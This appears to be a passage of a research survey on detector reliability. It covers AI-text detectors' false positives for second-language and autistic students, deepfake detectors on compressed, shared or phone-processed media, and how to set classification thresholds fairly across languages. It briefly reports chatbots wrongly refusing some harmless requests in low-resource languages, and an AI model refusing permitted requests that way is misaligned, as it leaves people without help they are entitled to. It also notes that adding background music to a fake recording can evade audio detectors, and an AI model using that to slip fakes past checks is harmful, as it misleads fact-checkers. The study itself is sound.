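### Commercial detectors under a cap

The most detailed recent audit of commercial detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), does not separate writers by language. It tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages written by four language models that were current in mid-2025. The table shows error rates at a threshold of 0.5. For missed AI text, it gives the range across the four models.

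| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first cap false positives, then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, which allows nine wrong flags in this collection, only Pangram kept its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero's false-positive rate was the same at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the human passages it wrongly flagged all scored near the top of the scale, and a moderately stricter threshold would not have cleared any of their writers.

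They also report that Pangram missed only about 1% of most models' text when wrong flags on human text were capped at 0.01%. In a collection of this size, that cap allows no wrong flags at all. Good evidence that the true rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 human texts without a single error. The researchers also adjusted the thresholds on the same passages they used for the comparison, which tends to make every detector look a little better than it would on new text.

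An institution with many international students can't assume these rates apply to those students. GradPilot's *AI detector false positive rates compared*, a commercial guide, repeats Pangram's own claim that it flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays. If true, that is a large change from 2023, though a sample of 91 essays can't rule out a true rate of about 3%. An independent test on several thousand essays by learners from different countries would be much more useful.

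There is even less independent evidence on Turnitin, although more than 16,000 institutions used its software in 2023, according to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Pratama tested its detector. Turnitin itself reports no statistically significant bias against English learners in texts of at least 300 words. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, a page for staff, adds that the training data included second-language writers. Including them is a sensible way to reduce bias, but it takes error rates to tell how well it worked.

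### Short texts

Turnitin set its 300-word minimum after finding more false positives in shorter submissions. The average predictability of a short text is less reliable because one or two unusual words can change it. If the words varied independently, the average for a 75-word answer would fluctuate about twice as much as the average for a 300-word essay. Some short human texts would then fall below a perplexity threshold by chance, and writers whose average is already close to the threshold would be most at risk. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

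Jabarian and Imas found that some detectors wrongly flag few human-written passages, even when the passages are under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.5%, depending on the type of text, and GPTZero between 0% and 3.3%. However, GPTZero missed more of the AI passages. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these short passages, which is reasonable when there is too little evidence.

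### Edited and corrected texts

Many second-language writers have someone correct their English before they submit it. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers with versions corrected by professional editors. Both versions had the same author and subject, so any change in score had to come from the editing. They tested 13 free detectors, and the table shows how often six of them flagged documents from before ChatGPT.

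| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Professional editing made MAGE less likely to flag writers' work as AI-generated, but made LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to do so. A student therefore can't know whether paying for a proofreader will make an accusation more or less likely. The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper gives different figures in different places, but the direction is consistent for each of the three detectors.

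The extreme rates reflect the choice of threshold more than second-language writing. Park and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector, though some detectors' scores were not designed for it. Jabarian and Imas found a rate of 95% for a similar detector on ordinary English passages, so RoBERTa's 93% is not by itself evidence of severe bias. Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, so they could measure the effect of style but not a gap between native and second-language writers. One member of Park's team works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

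Correction by a language model has a larger effect. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment with letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Shue, Jairath and Hu, who ran the experiment, add in their reply (2025) that the rates were similar whatever the letter writers' language background. Even so, people writing in a second language can be flagged more often overall, because they have more reason to ask for polishing.

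Pratama found that GPTZero classified 25% of the abstracts by non-native authors that language models had polished as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of those by native authors. The other two detectors showed no significant difference in scores. GPTZero's result is suggestive, but it might not remain significant after correcting for testing three detectors. The language models may also have changed more words in abstracts whose English needed more work, in which case the higher scores would be partly accurate.

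Both studies inferred authors' first language from where they worked. Du and Koga object that many researchers at US institutions grew up speaking another language. Misclassifying them as native English speakers would tend to make a real gap look smaller.

Flagging a polished text doesn't fit the usual definition of a false positive, because some of the words came from a machine. Whether the flag is wrong depends on what the university allows. If it permits grammar correction but its detector can't distinguish a corrected essay from a generated one, students who follow the rules can still be accused. Jabarian and Imas acknowledge this problem and recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, which would leave more of the lightly corrected essays unflagged.

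### Translated and scanned texts

Machine translation makes this problem more acute. When a student drafts an essay in Mandarin and translates it with software, the thinking is the student's but the software chooses the English words. A detector may correctly flag that wording as machine-generated, but a teacher who concludes that the student didn't write the essay would be wrong. None of the audits above reports separate error rates for translated essays, although translation is one of the most common ways second-language writers use software.

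They don't report rates for scanned pages either. Software that converts a scan into text misreads letters and inserts stray characters, which should raise perplexity and make an early detector more likely to classify the text as human. A trained classifier may respond less predictably. Al Ali and colleagues noticed that one of their detectors did surprisingly well on essays by Czech schoolchildren. The files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the screen. When the researchers replaced them, the false-positive rate rose from 28% to 58%. Copying an essay into another program could make the same change without the student noticing, so anyone checking a disputed score should use the original file.

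### Three complaints to an ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can complain about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged as largely AI-generated. The university questioned the student in a viva (oral examination) and then convened a misconduct panel, which found the student guilty of using AI without acknowledgement and of colluding with another person. The student had to retake the module and write a reflective essay, and was told to expect a 10% reduction in the overall degree mark.

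The university said the student had admitted in the viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. In the transcript, the student mentioned only looking up synonyms on Google, and gave writing in a second language as the reason. The university had also not looked at notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to, or considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision. It accepted the finding of collusion and did not decide whether the student had used AI.

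In a second OIA case, an international student received a mark of zero after a Turnitin flag and a viva. The student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and believed that the university allowed it for people whose first language was not English. The university held the viva long after the student had submitted the work and did not share its evidence beforehand. It then dismissed the appeal without properly considering the point about Grammarly. The OIA upheld the complaint and again recommended a fresh decision.

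The third student told the OIA that the same software had previously flagged another of their essays, and that the university had agreed they had not used AI in that case. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, reports that this student was autistic and that the university cleared them on reconsideration. There is much less research on autistic writers than on second-language writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes as anecdotal the evidence that detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's.

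At a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are independent. But a detector that wrongly flags a student's normal style will probably do so again. The errors then fall on fewer students, who may each get several flags, and a tutor could mistake the second flag for confirmation of the first.

The usual failure in the three cases came after a flag had started an investigation, when staff treated ordinary language help as evidence of guilt or gave the student too little chance to explain. The cases don't show universities punishing students on a score alone. Each university held a viva or a panel, and in the third case the OIA was satisfied that the panel had considered the essay itself. The cases also can't show how often universities accuse students wrongly, because the OIA reviews only a small number of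 complaints about AI.

### Universities that have dropped detectors

The University of Waterloo in Canada switched off Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025. In *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*, the university cites research that found detectors to be unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English. According to Aformeziem, the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses had done the same in 2024 and Curtin University followed in January 2026, but UK universities have not.

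Waterloo argues that detectors are unreliable based on papers from 2023 and 2024, and Aformeziem's argument that they are biased relies heavily on the 61% figure from 2023. Those results are a poor guide to the best detectors of 2025. A university could reasonably choose a better detector and test it on essays its international students wrote before ChatGPT existed.

Another objection to AI-text detectors is that they give only a score, which neither the tutor nor the student can check against anything. When plagiarism software flags a passage, by contrast, a tutor can read the source it matched. Even if a detector had a very low false-positive rate, an honest student it flagged would have no specific evidence to answer. Where fewer students cheat, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

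Teachers who stop using a detector still form their own suspicions. In the study by Stowe and colleagues, people were generally poor at recognising machine-written essays but showed no significant bias against the groups tested. Experience seems to help a great deal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an experiment in which five daily users of language models made one error on 300 articles, though few universities could have five such readers check every essay.

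Aformeziem would rather universities changed how they assess students, for example through oral defences and work submitted in stages. These methods give staff evidence of how a student worked, which a finished essay can't. When a reader called the problem economic, he conceded that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, which is why universities under financial pressure turned to detection software.

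## Deepfake detectors on compressed and low-quality files

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, often to imitate a real person. Deepfake detectors mostly look for traces too fine for people to notice, and compression tends to remove such detail. In most recent tests, detectors missed more fakes when the files were degraded. Some detectors also flagged more genuine files as fake, including nearly half of them in one test.

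### What compression does to a trace

Image generators enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, and this can leave faint, regular patterns that a camera would not produce. JPEG, the usual format for photos, splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. With a rounding step of 20, a coarse pattern's strength of 47 is rounded to 40, but a fine pattern's strength of 7 is rounded to 0. The picture looks much the same, but any trace of generation in the fine pattern is gone. Resizing, which is common in screenshots and messaging apps, blends neighbouring pixels and blurs these traces further.

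Detectors miss fakes when these traces are lost, but they can also flag degraded genuine photos that share the property they look for. AEROBLADE, for example, uses the autoencoder, the part of many image generators that turns compressed data into pixels. A generated picture changes very little when it passes through the same autoencoder again, so AEROBLADE treats a small change as a sign of generation. But a slightly blurred photo also changes little, because it has little fine detail to lose.

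In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of genuine photos, then blurred the photos slightly and saved them again. AEROBLADE flagged 48% of the blurred photos, while SimLBR, a detector trained on generated images, flagged 4%. Pandey's own detector flagged 5%, but it flagged 30% when he left blurred genuine photos out of its training data. Training on degraded genuine files can therefore prevent many false positives. Even with this training, a mild blur, or one resize and re-save, lowered the share of fakes his detector caught by 19 to 27 percentage points.

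File format can also affect detector scores. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that saving genuine images in WebP, a format common on websites, raised their scores by 0.9 standard deviations on one detector and 1.1 on another. Generated images' scores hardly changed. If genuine images' scores follow a normal curve, a threshold that flags 1% of the originals would flag about 8% of the WebP copies on the first detector and 11% on the second. A correction nearly restored the genuine images' scores, but it lowered those of compressed generated images by about one standard deviation, so the detectors would miss more of them.

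### FaceForensics++

The best-known early test of compression is now mainly of historical interest. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) altered faces in 1,000 YouTube videos and compressed the results with H.264, a video format that social networks use. The final version of the study reported these overall detection accuracies:

| | Raw video | Light compression | Heavy compression |
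|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
| Detector with hand-designed features | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| People | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |

These figures combine false positives and misses, so they don't show which kind of error increased. A harder test in the same study separates them. It used 1,000 single frames that the researchers had resized and compressed in ways the detectors' developers did not know. The best network flagged about 48% of the genuine frames as fake. This may be partly because the system labelled a frame as fake whenever its software could not find the face. Returning "cannot tell" for those frames would have avoided these false positives.

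### Files that people have shared

Fakes have changed a lot since 2019. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on videos, recordings and images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Detectors that had been almost perfect on older tests were close to chance. The AUC of the image detector NPR fell from 0.98 to 0.53, and it labeled 22% of genuine images as fake and missed 71% of fakes. Another image detector, UFD, labeled 99% of the genuine images as fake.

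Commercial detectors did much better. Chandra and colleagues report only accuracy, AUC, precision and recall, but we can estimate false-positive rates from these figures and the numbers of genuine and fake files in the dataset. The rates are about 1% and 4% for two leading image detectors, 7% for the best audio detector and 21% for the best video detector. These four detectors missed 16% to 29% of fakes. Error rates may be lower on ordinary files, since people had submitted files they found hard to judge.

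The dataset doesn't include the original files, so it can't show how many errors came from sharing and how many from new kinds of fakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did have the originals for *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X, two to six times each. They also made physical or on-screen copies and scanned or photographed them. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of genuine images flagged, then the percentage of generated images missed.

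| Detector | Original | After sharing | Scanned or re-photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 4 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 4 / 36 |
| DNF | 1 / 9 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 100 |
| SAFE | 12 / 2 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 98 |
| GramNet | 25 / 19 | 24 / 21 | 38 / 21 |
| GPT-4o | 7 / 4 | 10 / 21 | 23 / 31 |

After images were shared, 14 of the 17 specialised detectors missed more generated images, but only five flagged more genuine ones as generated. DNF had the largest increase in genuine images flagged, from 1% to 6%. SAFE flagged fewer genuine images only because it classified nearly everything as genuine. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o were more prone to false positives. Seven of the ten flagged more genuine images after sharing, and nine did after scanning or re-photographing.

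People found shared images difficult too. Before seeing any examples, participants who viewed images of subjects such as wars and disasters caught only 23% of the shared fakes and wrongly called 21% of the shared genuine photos AI-generated. After seeing two examples of each kind, they caught 42% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 18% of the genuine photos.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found that the images misclassified by a combination of five detectors were more heavily compressed than the rest. There were 66 false positives and 40 misses among 2,000 images. The comparison pools both kinds of error, so it is weak evidence that compression causes false positives in particular.

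*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that gives a better picture of current models. It contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught an average of 28% of the fakes and flagged 12% of the genuine photos. Eight general-purpose models caught 52% and flagged 6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall, catching 60% and flagging only 1.6%.

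That false-positive rate is encouraging, but the genuine photos were credited images from sources such as news sites and archives. Witness footage filmed on a phone and forwarded several times may be harder to recognise as genuine.

### Recorded voices and phone calls

A phone call could make a detector miss a fake voice or flag a real one. Traditional calls carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes any trace of voice synthesis outside that range. Many mobile phones also compress speech by sending a description of the voice's sound and pitch, which the other phone uses to rebuild the voice. Even a real speaker's voice is then partly synthetic, and a detector trained on clean recordings could plausibly flag it.

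There seems to be little published evidence on how often this happens. The recordings in Deepfake-Eval-2024 average about 45,000 samples per second, compared with 8,000 for a traditional phone call, so they are a poor substitute for a test on phone audio.

Chandra and colleagues did test other difficult conditions, using three open-source audio detectors they had retrained on part of their data. Accuracy was about 7% lower for languages other than English, 8% lower with background noise and 18% lower with background music. Music sharply increased misses, so someone who adds it to a faked recording may get past a detector. For language and noise, the researchers report only the change in accuracy. They did not compare accents, so their results can't show whether, for example, speakers of Nigerian English are more likely to be flagged than speakers of American English.

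Retraining helped considerably. One detector, P3, had flagged every genuine clip at its original threshold. After retraining, it flagged 12% of genuine clips and missed 18% of fakes. The best commercial detectors did slightly better, but the test may favour them because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings. When they could not trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it and it also sounded fake.

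### Cheap phones and expensive phones

A device can change a file without its owner noticing. The small sensors and simple lenses in cheaper phones can produce soft, noisy pictures, and some detectors mistake softness for a sign of AI generation. Owners of these phones might therefore have more of their real photos flagged as fake.

But detectors may also wrongly flag photos from expensive phones. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, argue that modern phones compute photos instead of just recording them. A phone may combine several frames taken in quick succession, merge pictures from different lenses, and use a neural network to remove noise. Some of these networks are closely related to the ones that generate images, so a detector could mistake the phone's processing for signs of a fake. On this theory, phones with the most advanced processing would produce the most false positives.

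Keuper and Keuper ran six older detectors on genuine iPhone photos from the web and on a few dozen they took themselves. The table shows the percentage of photos flagged.

| Detector | Web, iPhone 4 | Web, iPhone 12 Pro | New, 13 mini, good light | New, 13 mini, poor light | New, 15 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| DCT | 15 | 11 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Fusing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
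| GRAM | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| LGrad | 38 | 17 | 78 | 60 | 80 |
| DIRE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Among the web photos, three detectors flagged the older phone more often. Among the new photos, four detectors flagged the 15 Pro most often, and DCT flagged the 13 mini only in poor light, when a phone does more processing. Neither result is strong, because the test used only iPhones and, judging by the percentages, apparently only five to ten new photos per condition. The new photos were also RAW files, which had not been shrunk and compressed as most web photos are, so the file type may have caused some of the errors.

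A much larger test is also inconclusive. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve detectors on genuine smartphone photos from the web, using 9,115 photos for all but the slowest detector. Several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the photos when their thresholds were based on older generated images, but between 17% and 91% when the thresholds were based on modern ones. UnivFD's rate rose from 0.2% to 39%.

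These rates are alarming, but they are weak evidence that phone photos are unusually hard to classify. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged genuine images at the same rate as it missed fakes on a modern test set. The best detector had an AUC of only 0.62 on that set. If its scores are normally distributed, its threshold also flags about 41% of the genuine images there. Rates far above this do suggest that some detectors have particular trouble with phone photos.

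The photos came from a pool in which 90% were from Apple or Samsung phones and only 0.03% were from models released in 2021 or later. von Stryk and Keuper classified phones by how much neural processing they do, not by price. No published study seems to compare false-positive rates by phone price or by the region where people took the photos. The claim that owners of cheaper phones bear more false positives therefore rests on plausible mechanisms, and another plausible mechanism would have the opposite effect. Researchers could test the claim by photographing the same scenes with cheap and expensive phones, sending all the pictures through the same apps and comparing how many from each group each detector flags.

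### Journalists and fact-checkers outside the West

WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, to which people can submit suspicious files. *TRIED*, a 2025 report by anlen and Wojciak, draws on these cases, the Force's specialists' experience, and consultations with journalists, fact-checkers and technologists. It finds that detectors often underperform in real use, especially for people in the "Global Majority", roughly the world outside North America and Europe. It attributes this to problems with fairness, access and local relevance, and to results that users can't interpret.

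The report proposes a benchmark, also called TRIED, that evaluates tools by their practical impact. A detector that is accurate in a laboratory may be of little use to a reporter who has only a forwarded copy and gets a percentage with no explanation. Like users' complaints about Meta, the submitted cases are good evidence of such problems but can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. WITNESS has also worked with Microsoft and Northwestern University on a shared set of test files, last updated in spring 2026.

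A case from Myanmar shows the danger of relying on a detector's confidence score. In March 2021, weeks after a coup, the military broadcast a video in which Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon, said he had given Aung San Suu Kyi cash and gold. His face and voice seemed distorted, and people shared results from an online detector that rated the video a deepfake with more than 90% confidence. Specialists later thought it more likely that the recording was genuine, that the poor video quality had caused the distortion, and that he had spoken under pressure. By then, many people had dismissed the video as AI-generated. In 2022 a court under military rule convicted Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption over the alleged payments.

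The detector was probably wrong about the recording, but people had good reason to distrust the statement. A genuine video can show a prisoner's coerced confession, and deepfake detectors cannot detect coercion.

### Provenance metadata

A fact-checker can look for a record of where a file came from instead of inferring how it was made. Ordinary photo metadata lists details such as the phone model, time and sometimes location, but editing software can change this metadata or add it to a file that isn't a photo. Von Stryk and Keuper removed nearly 10% of about 1,035,000 web images whose metadata named a smartphone because they were probably illustrations, screenshots, maps or other non-photographs.

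Signed metadata is harder to forge. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program can calculate a digital fingerprint of a file and sign it with a secret key, so that anyone can check whether the file has changed. The signed record is useful for an original file but is easily lost or invalidated when people share copies. Recompression changes the fingerprint, many apps remove metadata on upload, and a screenshot is a new file without the old record. A platform that supports the standard can preserve the record of a file's origin by signing its compressed version.

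Visible labels can disappear in the same way. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and text describing the claim from 12 online posts. The general-purpose models' detection rate fell by 45 percentage points on these posts, but rose by one point on the 35 posts where cropping removed neither kind of clue.

Missing provenance is not evidence that a file is fake. Treating it as evidence would put the burden of proof on people whose phones don't sign photos, and on anyone who receives footage through an app that strips the signature. Some people also have good reasons to remove metadata. About 41% of the photos in the LAION-Mobile pool include the coordinates where they were taken, and sharing that location could endanger someone who has filmed soldiers or police. They can share a copy without metadata and keep the original for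 a fact-checker they trust.

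## Where to set the threshold

In each of these cases, somebody chose how high a score must be before the system acts, or left a default in place. Decision theory provides a rule for setting this threshold according to how harmful each of the two kinds of error is. A well-chosen threshold prevents more of the serious errors but allows more minor ones, and no threshold can recover information that the classifier failed to extract from a degraded input.

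### Weighing a false positive against a miss

Suppose a classifier correctly estimates that an input has a probability p of being harmful. If the system flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If the system leaves it alone, the expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

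Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold, as these invented examples show.

| Decision | Assumed ratio of costs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a comment | A false positive is twice as bad as a miss | 67% |
| Charge a student with misconduct | A false positive is 50 times as bad as a miss | 98% |
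| Block a request that could help build a weapon | A miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive | 0.01% |

The weapons threshold is so low that nearly all the requests just above it are harmless. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 follows the same logic. But the threshold depends heavily on a guess about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were only 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%.

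The rule also works in reverse. On a calibrated score, a threshold of 80% implies that a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, and a threshold of 25% implies that it is a third as bad. If Meta's scores were calibrated, its 2023 cuts changed this ratio twelvefold. A default of 50% implies that the two errors are equally bad, even if nobody considered whether they are.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) suggests that experts in the field decide how bad each kind of error is. In practice the deployer usually decides, and errors that harm other people affect it less. A university spends money on staff time and appeals, but an innocent student loses the term. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) observes that the lending threshold that is best for a bank may not be best for society, and the same is true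 of a safety classifier's threshold and its deployer. A deployer could publish how many missed violations it treats as equal to one false flag, and ask both likely targets of abuse and people it often flags whether they accept that ratio. They may well disagree, but they can argue more easily about whether one wrongly hidden comment is as bad as four visible insults than about a threshold of 0.8.

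The rule requires scores that are true probabilities in live use. Many developers train classifiers on a much higher share of harmful examples than the system will meet. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the odds of harm by the live ratio of harmful to harmless inputs and dividing by the ratio in training. If half the training examples were harmful but only one live message in 1,000 is, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in training and 9 to 999 in use, a probability of about 0.9%. The correction is unreliable if the wording of either kind of message has changed too, as with the wartime comments on Meta's platforms. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative that needs the scores only to rank inputs well. The operator tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

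### When a dialect raises only the harmless scores

In the earlier example with normal curves, a dialect raised harmful and harmless scores alike, and a higher threshold fixed the problem. Now suppose harmful messages score 3 on average in both the standard language and the dialect, while harmless ones average 0 in the standard language and 1 in the dialect. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

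| Writers and threshold | False-positive rate | Harmful messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard language, 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Dialect, 2.33 | 9.2% | 75% |
| Dialect, 3.33 | 1% | 37% |

If dialect speakers send 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, raising their threshold to 3.33 prevents about 820 false positives and adds 38 misses. The change is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 22 times as bad as a false positive, but it shifts the harm from errors from harmless writers to the targets of abuse. No threshold gives dialect speakers both the 1% false positive rate and the 75% detection rate that other people get, because the scores separate their harmful and harmless messages less well (AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.98 for other people).

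The shared threshold is also harsher on dialect speakers because it flags their messages at a lower probability of harm. With one harmful message for every 100 harmless ones, a message at the threshold, a raw score of 2.33, has an 11% chance of being harmful in the standard language and a 2% chance in the dialect. To flag messages at an 11% chance of harm in both, the operator would have to raise the dialect's threshold to about 3.25, which would wrongly flag 1.2% of harmless dialect messages and catch 40% of harmful ones.

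### One threshold or one per language

With one threshold for everyone, an operator doesn't need to know who wrote a message, and nobody can get gentler treatment by imitating another group. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that acting at the same level of risk for everyone also does the least total harm, if errors are equally harmful whoever suffers them. Where the harms and benefits fall mostly within one community, as they do with much abuse in Tamil, this is also the best policy for that community. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept exceptions, for instance where a wrong decision harms one group more than another.

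However, their argument applies to true probabilities, not raw scores. In the dialect example, applying one standard of risk requires two raw-score thresholds, so setting a separate threshold for each language can treat people equally. Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their postcode. Its scores are calibrated, but creditworthy people in poor areas get no loans. A classifier that gave every post in romanised Hindi the same score, equal to the base rate, would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

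Watermark detectors provide a clear test of separate thresholds. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model adds to its own text so that software can recognise the text later. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of watermark on three model families in eleven languages. With one shared threshold, the detector for one combination of watermark and model caught no watermarked text in any language, although its average AUC was 0.986. With a threshold for each language, set to the same false-positive level, it caught 80% of watermarked text.

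That result is an extreme case. For four of the six watermarks, separate thresholds hardly mattered when the models continued a given sentence, because the shared threshold already worked. Separate thresholds also helped little where the signal was weak. With chatbot versions of the same model family, the same watermark had an AUC of 0.85, and separate thresholds raised detection only from 4% to 15%. Nemecek and colleagues therefore recommend checking AUC whenever detection is poor. A high AUC means the threshold is in the wrong place, while an AUC near 0.5 means the detector can barely tell watermarked text from other text.

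A deployer needs labelled examples to set a threshold for a language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how many are needed, using 25 models that output a probability for each possible answer and tasks ranging from general knowledge to content safety. An application accepts an answer if its probability meets the threshold and otherwise escalates the case. A threshold that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English made them only 90% accurate in Tamil. When the researchers reset the threshold for each language, average accuracy was 93.7% with 50 labelled items, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

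But with the threshold reset to reach 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models could accept only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English. The choice of model often mattered more than the threshold. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy in Tamil, while the others lost 3 to 6. A deployer with many Tamil users may therefore gain more from changing the model than from adjusting the threshold.

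Even fewer examples can help if the model already recognises harm but reacts too weakly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three open chatbots in six low-resource languages, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. The chatbots refused 44% of harmful requests in these languages and 88% in high-resource ones. Their internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most cases, but the harmful requests scored lower than usual.

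Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on this internal activity, calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, and used it to push the chatbot towards refusing or answering. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 13%. Without the target-language examples, the same method led to refusals of 55% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and it made one of the three chatbots, Llama, worse. The examples helped, but part of the gain came from steering the model rather than from a better threshold. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of closed models don't have.

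Thirty-two examples can show roughly where a threshold belongs, but they are too few to confirm a low error rate.

### Equal false-positive rates

A deployer could instead choose each group's threshold so that harmless people in every group face the same risk of a wrong flag. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) show how to do this with any existing score. They also define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires both the false-positive rate and the miss rate to be equal across groups. They argue that such conditions improve incentives, because a decision-maker who can't let a poorly served group bear the errors has to accept worse results overall or build a better classifier.

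Equalized odds does create the incentive, but its immediate effect can be perverse. In the dialect example, a deployer that kept false positives at 1% could equalise misses only by reducing the share of abuse it caught in the standard language to 37%, the same as in the dialect. Requiring only equal false-positive rates creates a different problem, because a worse classifier can meet that requirement. Corbett-Davies and Goel used data on criminal defendants in Florida, where a model wrongly rated more black than white defendants as high-risk. They blurred the scores of black defendants, and the false-positive rates became equal when those scores were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. The 8B Qwen3Guard had few false positives in romanised Hindi for a similar reason.

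Using the same data, they assumed that the best threshold for detention was a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalising false-positive rates would require thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text swaps these two numbers, which contradicts their argument.) With those thresholds, more low-risk white defendants would go to jail, and black communities would face more crime from released high-risk defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, and for appropriate thresholds on calibrated scores.

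Separate thresholds work better when a classifier tells positives from negatives about equally well in both groups. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) reports results for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. With a threshold of 0.45 for everyone, the false-positive rates were 44.8% for black defendants and 22.0% for others, and the tool caught 72.0% and 49.3% of those who reoffended. With thresholds of 0.5 for black defendants and 0.4 for others, the false-positive rates were 34.3% and 32.5%, and the detection rates were 62.8% and 61.0%. This nearly closed both gaps, but it raised the false-positive rate for defendants who weren't black by about half.

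### Which conditions can hold together

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why some gaps have to remain. With b as the base rate, the error measures obey

false-positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The equation follows from the definitions. Precision fixes the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and the base rate and miss rate fix the number of correct flags for each harmless input. Suppose a classifier has 80% precision and a 25% miss rate in two languages, but 2% of posts are abusive in one and 10% in the other. Its false-positive rates must then be 0.4% and 2.1%. If base rates differ, an imperfect classifier can't have equal precision, miss rates and false-positive rates all at once.

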